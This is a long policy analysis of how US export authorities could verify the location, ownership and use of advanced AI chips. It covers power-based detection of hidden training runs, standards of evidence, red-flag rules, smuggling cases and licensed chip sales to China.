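Nobody seems to have put Shavit's whole scheme into practice. Later researchers have mostly tested the simpler idea of recognising training from its physical effects. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 so they did not have to trust the chip's own readings.

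Both groups used labelled examples to teach their software to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also used a probe on one H200, but gave the software only recordings of the declared work and had it flag anything that looked different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the power draw of a whole data centre. Chips in a large training run compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls rhythmically.

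| Study | Results on undisguised work | Results when the operator hides training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected with the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected |
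| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated data) | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute windows detected, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work from power use would probably be difficult if the adversary were a state. These results are more encouraging. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests, the disguise that worked best against a whole-building meter needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

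False alarms would still be a problem at scale. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are hidden training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, their classifier would flag nearly all 10, along with about 30 other jobs. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, which went off while the chip was idle, so the true figure could be very different. An inspector would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

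Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method without setting off any alarms. The verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chip, and the operator can secretly run some training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. An inspector would therefore need to control what the chip runs while making the recordings.

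The whole-building method has not been tested in a real data centre; Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data. The method detects a rhythm, so other equipment that switches on and off about once a second could trigger a false detection.

These experiments also tested something other than what BIS usually needs to know. The November rule covers both training and running finished models. It exempts recommender systems, but none of the experiments was designed to distinguish those from other AI work. Nobody seems to have published a test of counting a data centre's chips from its power draw. The nearest thing to an error rate for that method is Newkirk and colleagues' 11.4%. Recognising training could still produce leads. If an operator says that 5,000 chips answer questions for Malaysian bank customers, but the power readings indicate weeks of large-scale training, BIS would have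 good reason to ask who the real customer is.

### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

Each of these checks reveals information that a company might prefer to keep private. Invoices list customers and prices, and assignment logs show when a company has started a large project. A training transcript is the most sensitive, because it contains the model and its data.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their power readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no model weights or training data. It is less clear that fast probes protect privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals of this kind to work out the structure and even the weights of AI models, so a foreign government could use a probe on a company's chips to spy as well as inspect. Verifiers should use the slowest meter that does the job, and they may not need such detailed readings. Gargiulo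 and Kulp recorded 10 million samples a second, but their method worked almost as well with 256 times fewer, and the whole-building method needs only two a second.

To keep transcripts confidential, Shavit proposes giving inspectors only hashes at first. The operator would later load the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the inspectors would learn only whether the transcript passed. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted equipment "a tall order". Heim and colleagues point to confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip certifies one fact about a job and keeps the rest secret. As of 2024, these techniques had not been fully tested in commercial data centres.

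Customer records also raise legal problems, because a US demand for data about European customers could conflict with EU privacy law. The European Court of Justice has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States under that law. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the allied government where the customer is based, provided that government shares some of the information with the US government.

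Much of this conflict goes away if the auditor only has to check that the chips are there. That requires total chip-hours billed, electricity use and serial numbers, none of which reveals anything about a customer's model. The auditor could read the invoices at the provider's office and report only the totals. The November rule does require customers' names, but mainly for companies with hundreds of chips, which have a weaker claim to anonymity than someone renting a single server.

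## What a match or a mismatch proves

If an auditor finds that a data centre's serial numbers, chip-hours and electricity use all match what the operator declared, how much this proves depends mostly on where the figures came from. If the operator copied them all from one spreadsheet, the match shows only that the spreadsheet is internally consistent. A mismatch is ambiguous too, because a late customs record and a stolen server can cause the same discrepancy. BIS has to act on such evidence anyway, and it needs much less proof to refuse a licence than prosecutors need to convict someone.

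### Grades of evidence

The table ranks evidence about where chips are, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's statement | Nothing about the chips themselves | Any lie or mistake |
| Matching documents | Careless forgery, and a shipment that never left if the carrier's own records match | Movement after delivery, and papers that one person wrote |
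| Visual count | A large shortfall | Replicas, borrowed servers and empty cases |
| Matched serial numbers | Borrowed servers that still have their own labels | Copied labels |
| Attested chips | Replicas and copied labels, among the chips tested | Chips that nobody tested, and movement after the visit |
| Agreement among independent sources | A lie or mistake by any one source | Collusion, and anything that none of the sources covers |

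An owner's statement is still useful because it commits the owner to one account that inspectors can test. US rules also prohibit false statements in export documents, so a lie can support a charge even if nobody finds the chips.

Some owners prepare their statements carefully. In May 2025, BIS detained Nvidia chips from a New Jersey warehouse where workers had been replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a company that investigators believe is fake. Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), an affidavit by a BIS special agent, alleges that the president of a Virginia technology company and several others then agreed on a false story about the customer so that BIS would release the chips. The alleged smugglers thought that an undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million to get them back, but they insisted on having their own inspectors see the chips first rather than relying on paperwork.

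Two sources are independent if the same lie or mistake could not have produced both. A customs filing and an invoice usually fail this test, because the exporter supplies the details for each. The evidence against ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, is more independent. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists three allegations: payments came from companies that the shipping papers did not name, customers had no apparent equipment for using the chips, and the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Each allegation could have an innocent explanation, but a single mistake is unlikely to explain all three.

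Evidence about who owns or uses a chip is weaker than evidence about where it is. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of thorough checks of a buyer's identity and ownership as medium, and of comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low, because a well-funded buyer can set up or acquire a plausible front company. An inspector might therefore be nearly certain that 1,000 chips are in Kuala Lumpur but much less sure who is behind the company that rents them.

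### "No evidence of diversion"

BIS could truthfully say that it had found no evidence of diversion after reading one letter from the owner, or after testing 3,000 chips. The letter is very weak evidence against diversion, since a smuggler would write the same thing. The tests could be stronger evidence, because they would probably have detected a large diversion.

How much a clean check proves depends on its detection probability, the chance that it would find diversion if there were any. If BIS starts from a 5% chance that a company has diverted chips, a clean check with a 90% detection probability lowers this to about 0.5%, while one with a 20% detection probability lowers it only to about 4%. A press release saying that a check found no diversion is therefore of little use without a description of the search.

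### How far a discrepancy raises the probability

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, applies in the same way to a gap. The inputs in this example are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for AI chips.

Suppose 2,000 companies own controlled chips and 5% of them, or 100, have diverted a substantial number. Inspectors find an unexplained gap at 90% of the companies that diverted chips. They also find one at 10% of the honest companies, because of late or careless records. The probability that a company with a gap has diverted chips is then:

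(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Suppose every company with missing chips says it sold them to a firm in Thailand. Inspectors ask the firm, which fails to confirm the sale for 80% of the companies that diverted chips and 10% of the honest ones.

| What BIS knows | Companies that diverted chips | Honest companies | Probability of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
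| There is a gap | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| There is a gap, and the buyer does not confirm the sale | 72 | 19 | 79% |
| There is a gap, and the buyer confirms the sale | 18 | 171 | 10% |

The gap makes diversion about six times as likely as before, but the company is still about twice as likely to be honest as not. The buyer's answer changes the estimated likelihood of diversion more than the gap did.

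These results depend heavily on the inputs. If 30% of honest companies had a gap, finding one would raise the probability of diversion to only 14%. If 1% of companies, rather than 5%, had diverted chips, the probability would be 8% after the gap and 42% after the buyer failed to confirm the sale. BIS would learn much more from a mismatch if it first reduced ordinary record-keeping errors.

The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among honest companies, but a company with careless records may trade with other careless companies. If buyers failed to confirm half of the honest companies' sales, the probability after both discrepancies would be 43% instead of 79%. A low power reading would be an especially weak second piece of evidence if the owner says the missing chips are in a warehouse, because storing chips would lower both the power reading and the count.

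### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test whether it is correct by visiting the things it lists, but they have to look for unlisted things to test whether it is complete.

Nuclear inspections in Iraq showed that checking whether a declaration is correct can miss activities left out of it. In the 1980s, Iraq declared the research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and IAEA inspectors checked them regularly. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors did not uncover this programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's heavy reliance on mechanical inspections of individual facilities.

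The IAEA then widened its search through the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997. Countries that accept it declare much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They also give inspectors access to more places and let them take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The IAEA now weighs a broad range of information about each country when it decides what to inspect.

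For a country with a standard safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to *all* nuclear material only if the protocol is in force and a wider evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. BIS could make the same distinction for chips. A Malaysian company might show inspectors every chip on its list while a subsidiary held 500 more under another name. BIS could then correctly find that the declared chips were present, but this would not show that the company had diverted none.

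Checking whether a declaration is complete should be easier for chips than for uranium in one respect. Uranium can be mined in secret, but only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so an undeclared chip still has a manufacturing record somewhere. An inspector can start from the sellers' records and look for chips that appear on no owner's list. However, a server leaves no residue in a hall it once occupied, whereas a swab can pick up uranium dust long after the material has gone, so the chip inspector has to rely on records and witnesses.

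### Knowledge and red flags

A discrepancy can have legal effects before anyone proves a diversion, because many duties under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, depend on what a company knows. Under the definition BIS quotes, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "high probability". BIS proposed in 2004 to drop the phrase and add a "reasonable person" standard, but the definition it applied in 2025 still had the old wording.

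BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out how exporters should handle red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to the wrong place, user or use. A company that sees one has to ask about it and then reassess all the information it has. If the answers resolve the concern, it can go ahead. Otherwise it should refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. A company that ships anyway risks being found to have had the "knowledge" that makes the shipment a violation.

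The listed red flags include a customer with little business background, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a buyer who declines routine installation. They also include uncertainty about who ultimately owns advanced computing equipment, and doubt about whether a past transfer had the licence it needed, even if the customer only wants a repair. A server builder that receives a repair request from a company with no record of buying the machine should therefore find out how the company got it. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS guidance from May 2025 treats a data centre without enough power, cooling or space for the chips it is supposed to house as a warning sign.

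The guidance also forbids companies to "self-blind". For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. But without a red flag or an express requirement elsewhere in the rules, exporters have no duty to verify what a customer says. This gives them a reason not to inspect, because an exporter that counts a customer's chips and finds 300 missing has a red flag to resolve before the next sale, while one that never visits may have nothing to resolve. The due diligence the November rule requires of chip exporters should weaken this incentive, depending on how strictly BIS applies it.

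A company can also have knowledge that no single employee has put together. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes how Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, kept supplying a Chinese military university through an alias after BIS had restricted sales to the university. The alias's address closely matched one on the university's campus. Finance staff could find no website or credit history for the alias, and technical staff had installed hardware at the university's own sites. Nobody alleged that Cadence's one export control officer knew these facts, and the company had obtained a letter assuring it that no prohibited user was involved. Cadence still paid about $140 million to settle the civil and criminal cases in July 2025.

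Companies can disagree about whether a fact is a red flag. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, stood by the company's checks on Megaspeed, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear. BIS's list of red flags mentions customers with little or no business background, and billions of dollars' worth of orders from such a customer seem to call for an explanation. The lack of revenue does not prove that Nvidia ignored a warning, because every new company starts without revenue. Teter later supported stopping sales to Megaspeed because of compliance concerns.

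### What each decision requires

The same gap can be more than enough for one official decision and far too little for another.

| Decision | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Refuse a licence | No proof of a violation |
| Add a company to the Unverified List | A check that officials could not complete satisfactorily, for reasons outside the US government's control |
| Add a company to the Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so |
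| Bring a criminal complaint | Probable cause |
| Impose a civil penalty in a contested case | A preponderance of the evidence, which means that the violation is more likely than not |
| Convict someone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant acted wilfully |

A licence decision is about future risk, so BIS can refuse a licence because that risk is too high. Where BIS presumes refusal, the applicant has to give it a reason to approve. For the Entity List, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) requires "specific and articulable facts". A documented gap might meet that standard, but a vague suspicion would not. The affidavit in the New Jersey case states that it is intended to show "merely" probable cause, so its allegations need not meet the much higher standard of proof required at trial.

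BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company for shipping without a required licence even if the company did not realise it needed one. Other charges depend on knowledge, such as selling or servicing a chip despite knowing that someone exported it illegally. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule on remote access also depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. A mismatch that appears a year later would not by itself make the original sale unlawful, although it would affect the next sale.

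In the Bayesian example, a 32% probability of diversion could justify delaying a licence. The 79% probability after two discrepancies exceeds "more likely than not" but would still make a weak civil case by itself. It describes companies with similar discrepancies, whereas BIS has to prove that this company made an unlawful export or transfer. A count shows that a chip is missing, but not who moved it, when, or where it went. Investigators need shipping records, messages, bank transfers or a witness to establish that.

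### After a failed or refused check

BIS can put a foreign company on the Unverified List if BIS cannot establish that the company is a legitimate and reliable recipient. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, current to August 2026, gives three examples: the company cannot show what happened to the goods, officials cannot find or contact the company, or the host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check. BIS cannot list a company merely because BIS itself did not get around to checking it.

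As soon as a company is listed, sellers can't use licence exceptions to supply it. Before supplying goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement in which the company declares the end use and promises to cooperate with checks on anything it received in the past five years. A buyer of controlled chips in Malaysia now generally needs a licence anyway, so listing that buyer mainly serves to warn sellers and make it harder for the buyer to get other goods.

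BIS may also use the Unverified List when it lacks the evidence to add a party to the Entity List, according to *Exports Restricted to 32 Entities Added to Unverified List*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Removal from the Unverified List does not prove that BIS has found the chips a company received. To be removed, a company normally has to pass either a post-shipment verification or a visit before a new licence, and the visit may confirm that the company is real without locating chips it received two years earlier.

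The Entity List is harsher. Sellers need a licence for whatever goods the company's entry names, and the entry sets out how BIS will review applications. BIS's examples of conduct that can lead to a listing include blocking an end-use check by denying access, withholding information or lying. BIS can also list an address with a high risk of diversion, so that sellers need a licence to supply other companies there too. This helps against smugglers who close one shell company and open another in the same office.

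BIS can move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if it still can't complete a check after 60 days, according to Export Compliance Daily. A BIS official credited the 2022 policy change with improving Chinese cooperation. The threat of being moved to the Entity List works only if BIS tracks its deadlines, which it had trouble doing for overdue checks in China.

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to certain companies that listed entities own, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, listing a company that refused an inspection does not automatically restrict a subsidiary with a different name, although the connection might still be a red flag.

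### Who should have to explain a gap

BIS could go further and presume that missing chips have been diverted unless their owner shows otherwise. The owner usually knows what happened to them, and an honest company can produce a chip, or name the manufacturer or recycler that has it, far more easily than BIS can search several countries. If BIS always had to prove diversion, keeping poor records would protect a company better than keeping good ones.

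The rules already shift the burden of proof to companies in some cases. The Unverified List applies to companies that can't show what happened to their goods, even if BIS has no evidence of a crime. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips if BIS has not approved the designer. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

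But most companies with a gap may be honest, as 190 of the 280 were in the Bayesian example. A company may have thrown away a broken chip years ago, or sold chips to a buyer that has since gone out of business. BIS has acknowledged that checks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the company's cooperation. It would also be unfair to penalise a foreign company for lacking inventory logs that the rules do not generally require. And a company under pressure to explain a gap may invent a document, which would give BIS more evidence of the weakest kind.

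The case for shifting the burden of proof to chip owners seems strong for future shipments and weak for punishment. If a company can't explain 300 missing chips, BIS can reasonably refuse to let it buy 1,000 more, because BIS can reverse a mistaken refusal but may be unable to undo a mistaken approval. The government should still have to prove a violation before imposing fines or prison sentences. BIS would also need to require inventory records first, allow for ordinary errors and give owners a fixed time to respond. It should accept an explanation only after someone other than the owner has confirmed it.

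### What a finding should state

Besides what Avellar and Grunewald want in an inspection report, a reader would need to know which chips the inspectors were looking for, when and how they looked, how likely they were to notice a problem, and who controlled the evidence.

For the Malaysian company whose adjusted book inventory was 1,521 chips, a defensible finding might read:

On 20 January 2027, sellers' records and confirmed sales indicated that the company should hold 1,521 chips. Inspectors found 1,500 of them by serial number at its data centre and eight more in a warehouse that the company had declared beforehand. The manufacturer confirmed that it had replaced another ten, and inspectors found the replacements. Three remain unexplained. BIS tested 60 of the 1,518 chips, chosen at random during the visit, and all gave valid signatures. BIS generated the challenges and checked the replies.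 If 5% of the 1,518 had been replicas, this test would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company supplied the list of storage sites, and inspectors did not search for others or examine who used the chips.

Such a finding is longer than "no evidence of diversion", but another inspector could check it. If a builder later reported selling the company 200 chips, and that sale was missing from the list, BIS would know that the book inventory was wrong and that the inspectors had never looked for those chips.

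## Diversion that inspection and reconciliation would miss

Two hundred chips that a builder forgot or declined to report are only one example of what a careful inspection can miss. A smuggler may divert servers before they reach any data centre, or remove them the day after the inspectors leave. The host government may not let inspectors in. Or a company that the rules exclude may be using the chips even though every one is where it should be. BIS is missing different evidence in each case, and some of it would be much easier to get than the rest.

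### Chips that never reach a data centre

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips at the country's main airport. The shipping papers described them as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another without the permit Malaysia requires. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate they hold responsible for five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when officials seized 72 servers. They would not say where the chips came from or were going.

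The 30 servers were worth about $400,000 each, so they probably held eight chips apiece. If the other 72 servers were similar, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips. No inspection of a Malaysian data centre would have found these chips missing, because they were passing through an airport free trade zone and no Malaysian owner would have had them on its books. The discrepancy would have been in the first buyer's records, in a country that officials did not name. The seizures also give little idea of how many shipments got through, since customs can only count the attempts it knows about.

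A registry with a deadline for each chip's first location check would reveal most losses of this kind, but perhaps three months late and without showing the route the chips took. Tracing seized servers by serial number could be faster. The builder could look up who bought each server, and BIS could then ask that buyer to produce everything else it had bought.

Trade records can reveal shipments that nobody stopped. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about half a percent of what Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly spent. The average export was worth about $270,000, less than the price of one H100 server. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so its total excludes servers described as electric components, or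 as the tea and toys mentioned in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars. Fifty-six chips is a tiny number, and the records are of little use for measuring total diversion, but they identify buyers inside China, which no inspector in Malaysia could do. If BIS could get the serial numbers of even a few of these chips, it could trace those chips back to their first owners.

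US agencies have hidden trackers in some shipments they consider likely to be diverted. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relays a Reuters report that the trackers are often in the packaging of servers from builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and occasionally inside the servers. Dell said it was not aware of the programme, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

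A tracker can follow a server in transit, when its chips have no power and can't respond to a location check. It also records the route, which prosecutors need and a stock count doesn't show. But a tracker in the packaging follows the box rather than the chip, and Reuters' sources said that smugglers had begun to look for trackers and sometimes removed them. Agents also choose shipments they already suspect, as BIS does for its own checks. Tracking a small random sample of shipments to high-risk countries would give an estimate of how many are diverted, if host governments tolerated it.

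### Chips removed after an inspection

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. The technology news site The Information made the accusation in December 2025, citing unnamed people. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to support the accusation and thought such a scheme far-fetched, but would pursue any tip.

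The accusation is unproven, but even a flawless inspection could miss such a scheme. The servers would be genuine and on the list, and their chips would pass attestation. In the Super Micro case, an inspector could have discovered the alleged replicas, but here nothing would be wrong until after the visit.

A large order can trigger an inspection and still be diverted. Epoch AI cites reporting on a broker calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order's size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips as diverted.

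Return visits would help somewhat. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-six chance of returning each month, or two visits a year on average. An owner who emptied the hall just after a visit would have a 69% chance of going unnoticed for two months, about as long as DeepSeek's cluster needed to train V3, and an 11% chance of going unnoticed for a year. BIS would learn at the next visit that the chips had gone, but by then they would probably be running in China.

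For chips that are registered and normally online, frequent location checks would cut the delay in detecting diversion from months to about a day. Checking monthly electricity bills would be cheaper but slower, and would reveal an emptied hall much more reliably than the loss of a tenth of its chips.

Nvidia now requires companies seeking Nvidia Cloud Partner status, particularly in Southeast Asia, to enrol in its software for monitoring where chips are, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). The requirement applies only to companies that want the status, and enrolling does not automatically oblige them to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. The requirement would be much more useful to BIS if Nvidia had to report chips that stopped responding.

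### Small purchases and false scrap claims

Some smugglers buy a few servers at a time, so no single purchase is large enough to prompt a visit from Nvidia. The model behind the CNAS estimate includes one route in which shell companies in several countries buy small lots from resellers and send them on, and another in which real cloud companies serve as fronts.

Random selection can still detect diversion when purchases are split this way. If 1,250 companies each bought one eight-chip server and sent it to China, 10,000 registered chips would be missing. With one million chips in the registry, 230 random checks would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. But if BIS exempted purchases of eight chips or fewer, none of the missing chips would be in the registry, so random checks could not select them.

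Even without the exemption, BIS might not realise what it had found. A small firm that can't produce its only server could have suffered a theft or gone out of business. Payments, addresses and freight companies would show the firm's connection to others, but each seller has this information only for its own customers. If BIS caught three such firms and bank records linked them to 200 others, it would have about 1,600 chips to look for instead of 24. Pooling sellers' records would probably help more than further visits.

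False scrap claims can also be small. Among 10 million chips, about 45,000 would fail each year at the replacement rate found in Illinois, and 500,000 at the rate in the 2023 CNAS paper. The difference of about 455,000 is larger than the roughly 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2025. If BIS accepted every scrap claim without knowing the true failure rate, false claims could hide a full year of smuggling.

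Inspectors who knew the normal failure rate accurately could detect an owner who falsely reported many failed chips, but not one who falsely reported a few. At the Illinois rate, an owner with 1,000 chips should have four or five failures a year. Ten would look high, but about one honest owner in 60 would have that many by chance. If 1,000 owners of this size each falsely reported five failures, 5,000 chips would go missing.

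Having the manufacturer or recycler confirm every failed chip would close most of this gap. To falsely claim that a chip had failed, an owner would then need a convincing substitute or a dishonest recycler. Claims that chips were lost in a fire would still be hard to verify.

Working chips that an owner retires need the same treatment, because they can still be worth smuggling. Tang and Tran (2026) mention in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that US data centres are already decommissioning H200s, which China can now buy only under licence.

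### Licensed chips in China

Inspectors depend on the host government almost everywhere. In November 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips in the Megaspeed affair had gone through Singapore to other countries and that "obviously we cannot investigate all that's happening in these countries" (*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed*, 2026). China is the hardest place to inspect because its government has the least reason to help enforce controls aimed at Chinese companies.

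Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for H200s case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show whether the chips BIS approved ever arrived.

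Deliveries seem to have been much slower than approvals. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report relayed in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

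BIS can verify more about these chips before they leave the United States than afterward. Every shipment has to pass through an American laboratory, which could record the serial number and public key of each chip, even if it tested the performance of only a few. That would give BIS a complete list of licensed H200s at little extra cost. An inspector who found an H200 in Shanghai could then tell at once whether it had come through the licensed route.

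The next good opportunity to inspect the chips would be in Hong Kong, where checking them in a few warehouses would be far easier than checking them across dozens of data centres. If BIS tested a random 300 of the 600,000 chips and all of them passed, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 6,000 were missing or fake. Hong Kong's authorities would have to allow the tests, and somebody would have to unpack the chips and supply power.

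A location check proves less on the mainland than it would in Malaysia, because a licensed H200 is allowed to be in China. A reply from near Beijing could equally have come from a chip in Baidu's data centre or one in a military laboratory across town. Nvidia may also first have to extend its location software from Blackwell chips to the older H200. The check would be more useful for chips that have to stay outside the mainland, although Hong Kong is too close to Shenzhen for timing to distinguish the two cities reliably.

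Possession and use are even harder to verify. Tang and Tran say end use inside China is "structurally very difficult" to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and China's policy of military-civil fusion blurs the line between commercial and military work. BIS could ask buyers to bring randomly chosen chips to a US consulate, but China's government could forbid this.

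If China allowed random visits with attestation, BIS could verify the licensed chips' locations about as well as it could in Malaysia. It would learn much less about how the chips were being used, because it would be hard to check a Chinese operator's logs and customer records against sources that neither the operator nor the government controlled.

BIS can refuse the next licence until the buyer accounts for the last delivery, but this gives it leverage only while the buyer expects another delivery. Beijing has limited H200 imports to favour Chinese chips, and Nvidia has now stopped selling, so a buyer that already has its chips may see little reason to satisfy an American inspector.

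### The empty office in Beijing

BIS can also check a buyer before it approves a sale, but it seems to have done this badly in at least one case. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their *New York Times* report, describe visiting the registered address of a company called New Matrix, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. They found a bare shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been, and the building's directory did not list the company.

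New Matrix was 17 months old. Staff at the park's management office had no record of it, and corporate records connected two of its main owners to companies linked with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. According to Times of AI's summary of the report, two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The company did not respond to the newspaper.

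The newspaper reported that the government allowed New Matrix to build the chips into AI servers, but later accounts changed this detail. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes New Matrix as approved to purchase H200s, and Mills writes that BIS approved sales to it. An assembler passes its servers on to other companies, so inspectors would have to follow the chips there too, and an empty office at the assembler would make that difficult.

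The *New York Times* had reported in September that Maginfra, another company approved to handle H200s, also had an office that appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. People familiar with the approvals told the newspaper that BIS had cleared about two dozen Chinese firms in all.

An empty office does not prove diversion, since companies often register one address and work at another. Nor do ownership ties show who would have received the servers. BIS said it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and Nvidia said it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms.

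The reporters' visit required no special access. BIS could have asked New Matrix where it planned to assemble the servers, sent somebody to see the workshop, and refused the licence if there was no workshop or China blocked the visit. That would have shown whether the company had anywhere to do the work, though not who owned it. BIS may have been short of time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals.

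### Chips that stay in place while an excluded company uses them

Unauthorised remote use removes no chips from the inventory, and every chip can pass its location check. Detecting it requires evidence of who the customer is.

Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, show how large such arrangements can be. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries a Reuters report on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. They include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, both of which amended an existing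 agreement to supply computing power.

The records are evidence of a commercial relationship, but only indirect evidence of who used the machines and what they did on them. They do not include the end users' names or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, and they do not show hardware reaching China.

The prices give a rough idea of the scale. Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. The GB300 chips Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each, or $3.2 million for a rack of 72. If the systems were such racks, the 440 systems would contain nearly 32,000 chips. At the B200's rating, that is about 95 times the threshold in November's rule.

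If that guess is right, the deposit would also have covered the full price of the hardware. A customer that pays that much in advance looks more like a buyer than a tenant, although a supplier might reasonably want such security before ordering billions of dollars' worth of equipment. The difference matters because the United States treated selling a chip very differently from renting out its computing power.

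| Period | Renting computing power to Apex | Supplying the chips themselves to Apex |
|---|---|---|
| From late 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Generally lawful, subject to limits on end uses and sanctioned customers | Needed a licence, because Apex's parent is Chinese |
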